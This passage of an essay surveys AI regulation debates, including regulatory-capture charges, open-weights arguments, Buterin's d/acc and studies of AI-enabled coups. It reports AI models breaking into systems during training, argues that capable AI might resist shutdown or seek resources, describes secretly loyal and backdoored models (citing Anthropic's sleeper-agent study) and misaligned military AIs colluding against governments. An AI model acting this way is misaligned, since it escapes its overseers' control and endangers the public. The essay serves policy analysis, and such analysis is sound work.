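The memo is weak evidence of motive. It came from Google, while Altman runs OpenAI, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. Sernau advised working with the open source community and publishing the weights of some small models, and did not propose asking for regulation. He also predicted that open models would eclipse OpenAI's, but so far they have stayed somewhat behind the best closed ones. The memo is better evidence about fixed costs. A $10,000 filing would add 0.1% to the cost of a $10 million training run, but would make a $100 run cost about a hundred times as much.

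In June, Andreessen (2023) gave the charge its lasting form in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which applied Yandle's theory to AI but used Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing laws. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe, and the Bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open source. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote. As evidence he cited Dodd-Frank, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks grew much larger afterward.

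That example is only partly convincing. Dodd-Frank's costs did burden small banks, but several of the largest banks had bought failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, before the law passed, and the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s. Andreessen also defined Bootlegger so broadly that almost any critic would fit, counting people whose universities or think tanks pay them to "foster AI panic". Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links in that passage and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

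Andreessen conceded that exposing people's motives wasn't enough and that he had to answer their arguments. He answered that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The accusation depends heavily on that claim, because a rule against an imaginary danger can only do harm, and whoever profits from the rule looks like a fraud. If the danger is real, the profit is a reason to write the rule carefully. The break-ins during training make the toaster comparison hard to defend.

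The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarized Marc Andreessen's remedy as letting large companies and startups alike build as fast as they can, while denying the large ones any government-protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also has an interest here, because it invests in startups. It cites Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists as the reason it built a political programme to defend them. Yann LeCun made a similar complaint in November 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models. After Anthropic raised the alarm about a cyberattack that used AI, LeCun told a senator he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", Fortune (2025) reported. By Yandle's logic, a campaign against rules can also have backers who stand to profit from it.

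In October 2025, while working in the White House, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Newsom had signed SB 53 the month before. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

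If Anthropic was trying to capture the federal government, it was having little success. Eight months later the government made it switch off its two newest models. That doesn't clear the company, which could still want a friendlier regulator in future, but it is difficult to name a federal office that Anthropic controlled in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

By the summer of 2026, the charge was common on the American right. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) made it against Anthropic's stance on open models, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warned that more regulation would probably entrench the company. Sacks kept repeating the charge, and Fortune (2026) replied in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

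Then in September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said he didn't want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale is also an investor in Anthropic. If safety rules would make the company richer, he was arguing against his financial interest in it, which makes him a more interesting witness than most, though he has also invested in many other technology companies.

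### Erickson's case and the airline precedent

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made the fullest version of this charge in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years. He then turns to Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted Congress to require outside audits, which a large company can easily afford, but said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. He also wanted the government to mediate talks between rivals, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. Sacks had already told the companies to stop pretending that the law must give way "so you can form a cartel".

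Erickson also writes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and fund much of the AI safety movement, whose experts would end up advising any new agency. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei suggested, would inspect Anthropic, and Erickson wants someone in Congress to ask "who hired the man wearing the badge". The column ends with a disclosure that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of it.

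The airline claim holds up. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the board hadn't allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938, and it allowed none before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. In 1983, Yandle mentioned airline executives who wanted regulated fares back.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares is a poor match for AI safety rules, though. The board decided whether the public needed another airline, which encouraged it to protect the existing ones. By 1958 a separate agency, today's Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety. Congress abolished the control over routes and fares but kept the safety rules, and many new airlines started flying under them. So the precedent is good evidence against an agency that could refuse an AI company because the market already had enough of them, but much weaker evidence against one that checks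 whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

Other parts of the column are weaker. Erickson fears an approval process "keyed to model size", but a size limit, like Biden's reporting threshold, would exempt most startups and cover companies trying to reach the frontier. He names Meta as the most exposed competitor, but he also reports that it made over $60 billion in profit in a year while Anthropic had years of losses, so Meta could pay for audits more easily. Only a rule about publishing weights would hurt Meta, and he doesn't show that Amodei's audits would become one.

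He says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead and Moskovitz as one of several participants. Both men were paying for AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so they can't have started the movement to protect their shares. They do now have a financial interest in what the movement achieves, and his question about who pays the inspector is a good one.

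His strongest point is about the joint slowdown, because it doesn't depend on companies capturing a regulator. If the leading companies agree to move at the same speed, they limit competition between themselves as soon as they sign.

### Critics who want stronger rules

Many people who share Sacks's distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI want more regulation. The summary of Noah (2026), *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, begins "Trump is a fool to say no regulation's needed" and warns against leaving the solution to the two companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning that race. A joint slowdown would tend to freeze Anthropic's lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,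 call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own way to organize safety talks.

The AI Now Institute gives the most developed account. It says the attention governments gave to extinction in 2023 drew them closer to the industry and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination by faulty systems. Nearly all the safety work that followed was voluntary, and officials developed their testing standards alongside companies like Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies training data. When California proposed binding rules for the largest models in SB 1047, much of the industry fought the bill. Within fifteen months of calling regulation essential, OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047 and then gave it qualified support.

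Andreessen expects incumbents to win heavy rules that keep others out. AI Now describes a kind of capture he doesn't discuss, in which incumbents win light rules that leave them alone. SB 1047 is a difficult case for Andreessen because his firm and OpenAI both opposed it. He could reply that big companies want a licence, which shuts rivals out, and that the bill gave them duties without one. That reply is plausible, but he would be conceding that some safety rules don't protect incumbents.

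Companies can also influence regulators through their expertise. The New Republic argued in June 2026 that when Altman and Amodei talk about the awe-inspiring powers of their products, they present themselves as the only people who understand AI well enough to regulate it. The critics' own proposals have the same problem, because a new agency would need experts, and many of them work for a handful of companies.

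Some of these critics make the same accusation against e/acc. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, by the former technology executive Mike Brock, attacks Andreessen's manifesto for saying that markets should decide which technologies people build. Brock, who wants technology to stay under democratic control, takes this to mean that voters should have no say, and calls the result "21st century fascism in digital clothing". He also objects that treating progress as inevitable removes any need to consult the public, and that calling doubters "decels" is a way to avoid answering them.

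Brock's use of the word fascism weakens his argument, since fascists wanted an overwhelming state and Andreessen wants a small one. He is more convincing when he says that someone still holds power when the state steps back, and that in AI it would mostly be wealthy owners and investors. This objection applies more to Andreessen than to Verdon, who at least proposed a Second Amendment for compute. Brock doesn't explain how voters would stop a regulator from coming to favour the companies it regulates.

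### Where the two camps part

Both camps think the companies shouldn't write their own rules, but they disagree first about what concentrates power. Andreessen sees government rules as the barrier, so removing them would let competitors in. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, instead blame a lack of regulation. They argue that AI companies depend on data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and that a few giants came to dominate those markets because Congress never properly regulated them. They want Congress to fix this and set up a new expert agency. The record so far supports their account of the cause, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took the lead while the United States had no AI licence. A licence could still make the concentration worse.

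Accelerationists and anti-monopoly critics also disagree about whether a regulator can stay independent. Accelerationists take Stigler's "as a rule" to mean that capture is almost inevitable. Anti-monopoly critics think good staff and good law can prevent it. The end of the airline board supports their view, because Yandle credits reformers inside the agencies, including the board's chairman Alfred Kahn, with making a very great difference. But AI Now also reports that the Trump administration dismissed competition commissioners with a record of pursuing technology companies. A president who can do that can also bring a new AI agency under political control, which accelerationists fear more than having no agency.

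Both camps can find evidence in what has happened to the airline business since 1978. New companies can enter, and some have done very well, but mergers have left four airlines carrying most domestic passengers. An accelerationist would still prefer this to the old board, because new airlines are free to compete. An anti-monopoly critic would ask why the government allowed the mergers.

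## Open source and decentralization as safety measures

Someone who dislikes the big AI companies can download an open model and run it without them, whereas a passenger who dislikes all four big airlines has to wait for somebody to start a fifth. Accelerationists put much of their faith in open models because such models would let people escape an AI cartel without asking a regulator to break it up.

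Supporters of open weights expect them to protect people in several ways. Nobody can seize or switch off a model when thousands of people hold copies. The US government was able to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 in June 2026, but no official could have done the same to DeepSeek's R1, which has open weights. Customers can also leave a supplier more easily. A hospital that builds its software on a closed model has to accept changes to the developer's prices and rules, while one with its own copy can keep the old version or pay another firm to host it. Outsiders can also look for faults, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model, study its internal workings and publish the results without the developer's permission.

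Accelerationists' hope that open release will help people find and fix faults in AI models is weaker than it sounds. It comes from open source software, where a programmer who finds a mistake in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, can read the faulty line and send everyone a correction. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers can discover that a model is dangerous, but they can't repair the copies people already have. The most dangerous abilities often aren't mistakes, since a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

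Leaving a closed provider also costs money. R1 has 671 billion weights, or about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the full model takes at least nine of them, at tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Smaller models run on a laptop but are less capable. Most people who leave would therefore rent from a hosting company. That is still much better than having one supplier, since many hosts can compete to run the same model.

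### Howard's case for regulating uses

In July 2023, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, written by researchers with ties in many cases to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for powerful models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by licensing. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, wrote a careful reply from the open source side. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a critical review of the white paper.

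Howard grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may become the most powerful technology in history. If it doesn't, he thinks licensing would needlessly benefit a few companies, which would be regrettable but tolerable. He worries more about the case in which safety advocates are right about how powerful AI will be. This makes his argument harder to answer than Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, which fails if AI turns out to be dangerous.

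He starts from the fact that a language model is a general-purpose tool. Nobody can make a computer or a pen that people can't misuse, and he thinks the same is true of a model. So if a regulator insists on a guarantee of safety, the developer's only option is to keep the model private and let the public use it through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

People inside the company still have full access to the model. They can retrain it for new jobs, change its weights and use it to help build its successor, which widens their lead over everyone else. If the public gets most of its information through that model, insiders can also influence what it believes. The government would depend on them too, because officials would know less about the models than the companies they supervise.

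Everyone who wants power would then try to gain access. A model is a file, so spies and criminals could steal it through bribery, blackmail or hacking. A government or large company could train its own for around $100 million, Howard's figure for GPT-4. Ambitious people could seek jobs at the licensed companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Howard thinks real enforcement would require monitoring private computers, since gamers' graphics chips can also train models and people can pool them over the internet.

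Howard says both that nobody can keep models locked up and that locking them up would concentrate power. These views are compatible because the rules would stop honest people while thieves, states and rich companies found a way around them. But the more models leak, the more people have access to them, and the smaller the power gap he fears. If models rarely leak, the controls he calls pointless are working fairly well. His worst case requires enough leaks to give criminals access but too few to give it to everyone else. That could easily happen, but it isn't the only possible outcome.

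He would rather regulate what people do with AI than how they develop it. His proposals are fairly specific:

- People who cause harm with a model should be liable for it.
- Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and some connections should need a safety check first.
- Developers should publish how they built their models and data, much as food companies print nutrition labels.
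- Governments should protect the equipment an attacker would need, such as a benchtop DNA printer that could produce a pathogen.

He admits that protecting every DNA printer would be a big job, but says it would be much smaller than policing every computer. He adds that an AI can't exploit a weak point it can't identify, so defenders with good AI should be able to find the same weak points. This works if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers' and they have time to act on what they find. Identifying a dangerous printer might take an afternoon, but replacing every such printer in the world's laboratories could take years.

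Howard's distinction between use and development has held up worse. He wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That was reasonable when training mostly meant predicting text. Developers now also train models by letting them carry out tasks on computers, and the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during training. Howard could reply that a training run with internet access counts as a use, but then regulating use would mean regulating work inside the laboratory, which he didn't want.

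He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then makes that figure look badly overconfident. His main advice was for governments to wait and learn, which is riskier the less time there is.

The title refers to the Enlightenment, when reformers proposed giving everyone education and the vote, and elites thought ordinary people too wicked or foolish for either. Howard is right that elites have often underestimated the public. But the comparison is limited, because one person with a pathogen might do far more harm than one malicious voter among millions.

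### LeCun on who supplies the answers

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, made a related argument as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants instead of newspapers, encyclopedias and search engines. If a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China supplied all the assistants, they would control what most of the world reads. He thought democracies need varied assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. No single company could build assistants to suit every language and culture, so he wanted developers to publish capable base models that universities, newspapers and governments could adapt.

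In October 2023, Yann LeCun wrote to Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, that if the fear campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He said Tegmark himself would call that a catastrophe.

LeCun compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating near-supersonic transatlantic flights in 1925, before jet engines existed. He also expected good AI systems to stop badly behaved ones, as police stop criminals.

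LeCun's argument about the press is his best because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects a catastrophe can still object to three or four companies answering everyone's questions. His comparison with 1925 is less convincing now that laboratories have had to explain break-ins. His police comparison raises a problem for decentralization, since a police force has commanders, a budget and the right to use force, and LeCun would have to explain who gives these to the good AIs.

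The conduct of LeCun's employer, Meta, also exposed a weakness in the open source remedy, which depends on somebody spending a fortune on a model and then giving it away. Meta did so for years, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. LeCun left to found his own company a few months later. People who had downloaded Meta's earlier models could keep them, but they could not make Meta publish the next one.

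### Verdon's cheaper chips

Verdon wants open models to trail the leaders closely, so that "every kid in their mom's basement" can work on AI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that research is a search through possible designs, and that a civilization with more people searching will explore more of them. That is a good explanation of why open research moves quickly, but a weaker argument for its safety, because the search for better weapons also benefits from more people.

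Anyone searching for new ways to do AI needs hardware, and Verdon's company is trying to make it cheaper and able to run more AI in less space with less electricity. He told Fridman the aim was to "explode the variance of possible ways to do AI" by building the algorithms into the physics of the machine.

An ordinary chip uses energy to keep every circuit at a definite 0 or 1 despite the constant jiggling caused by heat. AI programs often need random numbers, for instance to generate an image, and the chip has to do extra work to produce them. Extropic's circuits use the jiggling to flip between 0 and 1 at random, and engineers set the odds with a voltage. When many of these circuits influence each other, the network tends to settle into the patterns that training has made likely. In October 2025 the company's researchers reported, from simulations, that such a machine could match ordinary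 chips on a simple image test using about 1/10,000 of the energy. Running a frontier model is much harder than generating small pictures, so it's too early to say how much of that saving would remain.

If it works and computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, a hobbyist could run models that once needed a small data centre. But a company with a million times the hobbyist's compute would still have a million times as much, because its chips would get cheaper too. So cheap chips don't by themselves close the capability gap that Verdon fears. They would help if some fixed level of AI were enough to live safely, such as an assistant that reliably spots fraud and guards a home network. They would also let a hundred machines pass Biden's old reporting threshold in under four months instead of 32 years, which safety advocates would find alarming.

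### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin likes open source and cheap hardware as much as Verdon does, but he thinks a world full of both could still go very badly. A month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed with much of it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He showed a chart of life expectancy over the past century in which the world wars appear as dips in a long climb, and he called the cost of even a decade's delay incredibly high.

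In Vitalik Buterin's drawings, opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He doesn't think maximizing profit will lead to a good one, so he believes people have to choose it deliberately. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that Buterin's essay brought together many ideas that people often think are in tension.

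Buterin also polled his followers that month. He asked whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for a technology too dangerous to give to everyone. He tried three possible monopolists on three platforms, and an overwhelming majority chose the delay every time. People who follow the co-founder of a blockchain probably distrust central authority more than most, so the poll isn't a guide to public opinion. But it shows that someone can fear concentrated power as much as Verdon does and still favor slowing down.

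Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them.

Being defensive isn't enough. A medieval castle was excellent for defence, but it belonged to a lord, and the peasants who sheltered in it had to do what he said. Buterin prefers the example of Switzerland, which is hard to conquer and also democratic. So he asks whether a technology favours the defender, and also whether it works without putting somebody in charge. His examples include:

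| Technology | What it does for people | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and ventilation | Remove viruses from indoor air | Whoever runs the building |
| Pocket air testers | Detect a virus in a room or a breath | The person carrying one |
| Vaccines with published recipes | Protect against a new disease | Any modern medical facility |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method | Prove a fact, such as being an adult, without revealing anything else | Mostly the person whose data it is |
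| Community Notes on X | Add corrections to misleading posts | Volunteers, on a company's platform |
| Solar panels and batteries | Keep the power on when the grid fails | The household or town that owns them |

Some of these measures are less decentralized than they look. X could turn off Community Notes at any time, and a proof of age still relies on a government or bank that recorded the person's birthday.

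Buterin's most detailed example is a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are expected within weeks. At first, most people take no special precautions because filters already clean the air indoors. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. Twenty years earlier, the same virus might have been five times worse than Covid.

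The arithmetic is believable. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters cut that average to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice, and doing so prevents three quarters of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75), or about 0.83. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infections would bring about 150 new cases. Without the filters, the average would be 1.65 and the tenth round would bring about 150,000. The filters make such a large difference because they work even for people who ignore the advice.

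Someone has to install air filters before an outbreak. A landlord who buys them pays the whole cost, but some of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building, so landlords will buy too few. Buterin pays for some pandemic research through his own fund, Balvi, but clean air for a whole country would probably need building codes or public money. d/acc may therefore depend on the state more than its name suggests.

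Better cyber defence similarly makes computers harder for anyone to break into, including an AI trying to escape its developers. In a September 2025 essay on openness, Buterin argued that people should be able to verify their hardware as well as their software, since careful programming can't protect someone whose chip contains a hidden back door. By 2026 he was also using the phrase "sanctuary technology", which a16z's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* defines as systems that offer safety and coordination without removing people's freedom.

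### Why takeover and tyranny go together

Verdon treats the fear of rogue AI as a distraction from the threat of tyranny. Buterin thinks both dangers arise from the same condition, a world where attacking is easier than defending. In such a world, catastrophe is a constant risk, and someone can always offer protection and then never give up power, because frightened people accept rulers they would otherwise reject.

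This is his main objection to e/acc. Giving everyone powerful AI might prevent the dictatorship its followers worry about, but if the AI is mainly good for attacking, the result could be a war of all against all and then rule by whoever wins. It also doesn't help if AI systems end up with more power than humans. He has compared island nations, which are protected by their surroundings and tend to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The comparison is suggestive but not strong evidence, since Britain and Japan were islands and both built empires.

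Buterin objects just as firmly to using central control to achieve safety. In one extreme published scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video to machines, which check it for signs of danger. Buterin argues that the people in control are often the source of the danger. He notes that several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which may have caused Covid, and that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the disease was airborne. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, but the WHO example supports his point on its own. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and a safety law would normally exempt them.

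The two men also disagree about the shape of AI progress. On the steady exponential that Verdon expects, two developers who grow at the same rate stay the same distance apart in proportion. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that this changes if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose capability x grows like this, because better AI speeds up work on AI:

dx/dt = x²

One developer starts with a capability of 1.1 and another with 1.0. After 0.8 units of time they have reached about 9.2 and 5, so the leader is less than twice as capable. After 0.9 units they have reached 110 and 10, and the leader is eleven times as capable. Real growth would run into limits on chips and electricity before capability reached infinity, as it does in the equation, but the leader might have taken over by then.

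If the best models double in capability every six months, they are about 1.4 times as capable as open models that trail them by three months. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same three-month delay becomes an eightfold gap. Verdon's plan to keep open models "not too far behind" therefore depends on progress not speeding up too much.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. It argued that there is time to develop air filters and secure computers if strong AI is half a century away, but that if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, speeding up the good technologies won't be enough and people will also have to slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered little more than vague appeals on this point.

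His first answer is liability, starting with users because they decide what the AI does. That should push developers towards tools that follow a person's intentions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and away from AI that acts on its own. Users may be poor or anonymous, so he would also consider holding deployers and developers liable. His most original idea is to extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. This would give data centres and laboratories a financial reason to provide the security that Howard also wanted. It would be hard on a small clinic with old computers, so a workable version would probably need insurance or an exemption for victims who had taken reasonable care.

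### The Buterin and Verdon debate of 2026

Buterin and Verdon discussed all this on a podcast that a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) dates to March 25. a16z released it again on April 9 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the title by which many listeners knew it. The setting was friendly to acceleration. Andreessen's firm produced the programme, and the other two speakers were Eddy Lazzarin, the technology chief of its crypto arm, and Shaw Walters, whose company Eliza Labs builds AI agents.

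In a debate of more than an hour and a half, the group spent about 18 minutes on open source and local AI, about 18 on autonomous agents and artificial life, and about eight on whether to slow AI down. a16z crypto presents the dispute as e/acc's wish to go as fast as possible against d/acc's wish to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. It is odd to attribute the concern about concentrated power only to d/acc, since Verdon has campaigned against such power since 2023.

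Going by what they had published before their debate, Verdon and Buterin agree on a good deal. Both want open models and want people to own the hardware that runs them, and both expect humans to merge with AI to some degree. They also share some interest in cryptographic identity. When Fridman asked about armies of bots, Verdon suggested a way for people to certify that they are human while staying pseudonymous, which is close to what Buterin hopes zero-knowledge proofs can do. The debate also included 14 minutes on crypto as a "trust layer" between humans and AI.

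Verdon and Buterin disagree about whether people can steer technological development. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that physical principles push the world towards whatever grows fastest, and that people can join in or "move back in the forest". Buterin thinks people can favour some technologies over others. The history of solar power supports Buterin, because governments in Germany, China and elsewhere paid for panels when they made little commercial sense, and the industry grew until panels became cheap. Verdon's own behaviour also supports Buterin. Verdon campaigns for open source and founded a company to keep chips from becoming a monopoly, so he must think the outcome depends partly on what people choose. Steering is harder when the dangerous option makes much more money than the safe one, as autonomous AI may well do.

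They also disagree about whether anyone should ever slow AI down. In an earlier debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, Verdon said people should work on policy and institutions, but that it was far too early. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a commentator sympathetic to Verdon, suggested a test for when the time had come. If developers told an AI to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft and it hacked the computer instead, the developers should probably slow down and work out why. The commentator thought Verdon felt much the same way.

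Something quite like that has now happened, with real companies' systems instead of a game. Verdon still opposes any AI regulation for now. He may have a different test in mind, but he hasn't said what it is, and his claim that it is "too early" to regulate is hard to dispute without a date or a condition.

If near-superintelligent AI started to do things that risked a catastrophe, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two, using controls built into industrial chips. He regards this as a last resort, to consider only if liability isn't enough. Verdon's warning about corruptible leaders applies to this proposal, since people would have a reason to bribe whoever ran the controls.

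## How safety advocates see concentrated power

Buterin's emergency brake on industrial chips would give somebody enormous power, and safety advocates disagree about how much power of that kind to accept. Accelerationists tend to think they are unconcerned about it. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control. Some would, and a few want treaties or global monitoring, but people in the same community have also written the most detailed studies of how a small group could seize power with AI. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration as its second most pressing problem, according to Forethought, a research group whose work influenced the ranking.

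### Whether owners control their AI

Both the cartel and the world government that Verdon fears would need an AI that obeys them. Safety advocates doubt that anyone will reliably have one, and the break-ins during training at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence for their view.

A company legally owns its model, but it controls the model only if the model lets people correct it or switch it off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a common argument that a very capable model might not, because power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. For example, an AI tasked with raising a shipping company's profits will raise them less if it is switched off, and more if it also runs the ports. It could therefore resist its owners without any ill will towards them.

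If so, ownership mostly determines whose system gets out of control, and giving the same design to a thousand owners leaves each of them with the same problem. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and eventually every country's military to depend on it. Developers will probably train these systems in similar ways. If the American and Chinese military AIs both turn out to be misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they have different goals. This is a serious problem for LeCun's hope that good AIs will police bad ones, and for Verdon's comparison with quantum computers, where spreading information out only helps if the errors are independent.

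The argument depends on whether its "if" is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Rose Hadshar of Forethought reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The break-ins have since shown that models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, though hacking a company is far short of taking over a country. Owners also still matter somewhat, because a careful one might notice trouble and stop training. Verdon could fairly add that an owner whom nobody else can inspect is more likely to miss it.

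### How a few people could seize power with AI

Verdon's fear applies most strongly if engineers solve the control problem, so that AI does exactly what the person in charge intends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025, is a long study of this case.

"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the plot collapsed within three days, partly because troops in Moscow would not storm the parliament building. AI systems that outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could do the work of all these people, and they would refuse only if somebody had trained them to. The paper argues that AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the most likely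 to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

One way to seize power is to make AI workers openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey presidential orders first and the law second, and rivalry with other countries might push an army to buy the robots before anyone had settled whom they should obey. Even without robots, loyal AI in the ministries could run surveillance, censorship and the prosecution of opponents. After the coup, a general strike would achieve little, since AI would do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped.

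An AI's loyalty can also be hidden. A chief executive could tell the AI systems doing the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. If AI already did most of the research, no employee would need to know. Unlike a human spy, a compromised model can have millions of copies. In 2024, Anthropic researchers demonstrated a crude version of such hidden behavior by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

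The third danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best AI to themselves, perhaps citing security, and use it to design weapons or hack an army's existing robots. They might not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed in barracks. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, since the people checking a model would have weaker AI than those who tampered with it.

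*AI-enabled coups* proposes safeguards for each of these:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or to plant hidden loyalties, and should publish those rules.
- Independent groups should examine models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties.
- Company security should hold even against the company's own executives.
- Several independent parties should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them alone.
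- Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments should avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary.

Verdon could accept much of this list. He would probably object to the proposal to enforce it through government contracts, regulation and legislation, since heads of state are among the suspects. Hadshar's answer is to divide power within the government as well. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she was excited about making sure that several branches of government have the best AI, among other measures. That would help a legislature that wanted to resist the president, but it wouldn't help much if the president's party controlled the legislature and didn't want to resist.

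Sharing access with several parties is also much more limited than publishing a model's weights. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* says that sharing powerful AI creates checks and balances but spreading it widely has risks of its own. Open weights would undermine a model's rule against coups, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to drop the rule.

In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates, a commenter connected human coups with takeovers by AI itself. If AI conquered a country on someone's orders and then handed over the power, the commenter wrote, alignment would seem to be working. But anyone attempting such a coup would probably also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. That seems right, and it means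 measures against coups also protect somewhat against AI takeover.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also ran in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of those scenarios involve a president, prime minister or dictator. The most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI and an elected leader joining forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. nonplus admits that the numbers come from gut feeling and a simple model that itself relies on gut feeling.

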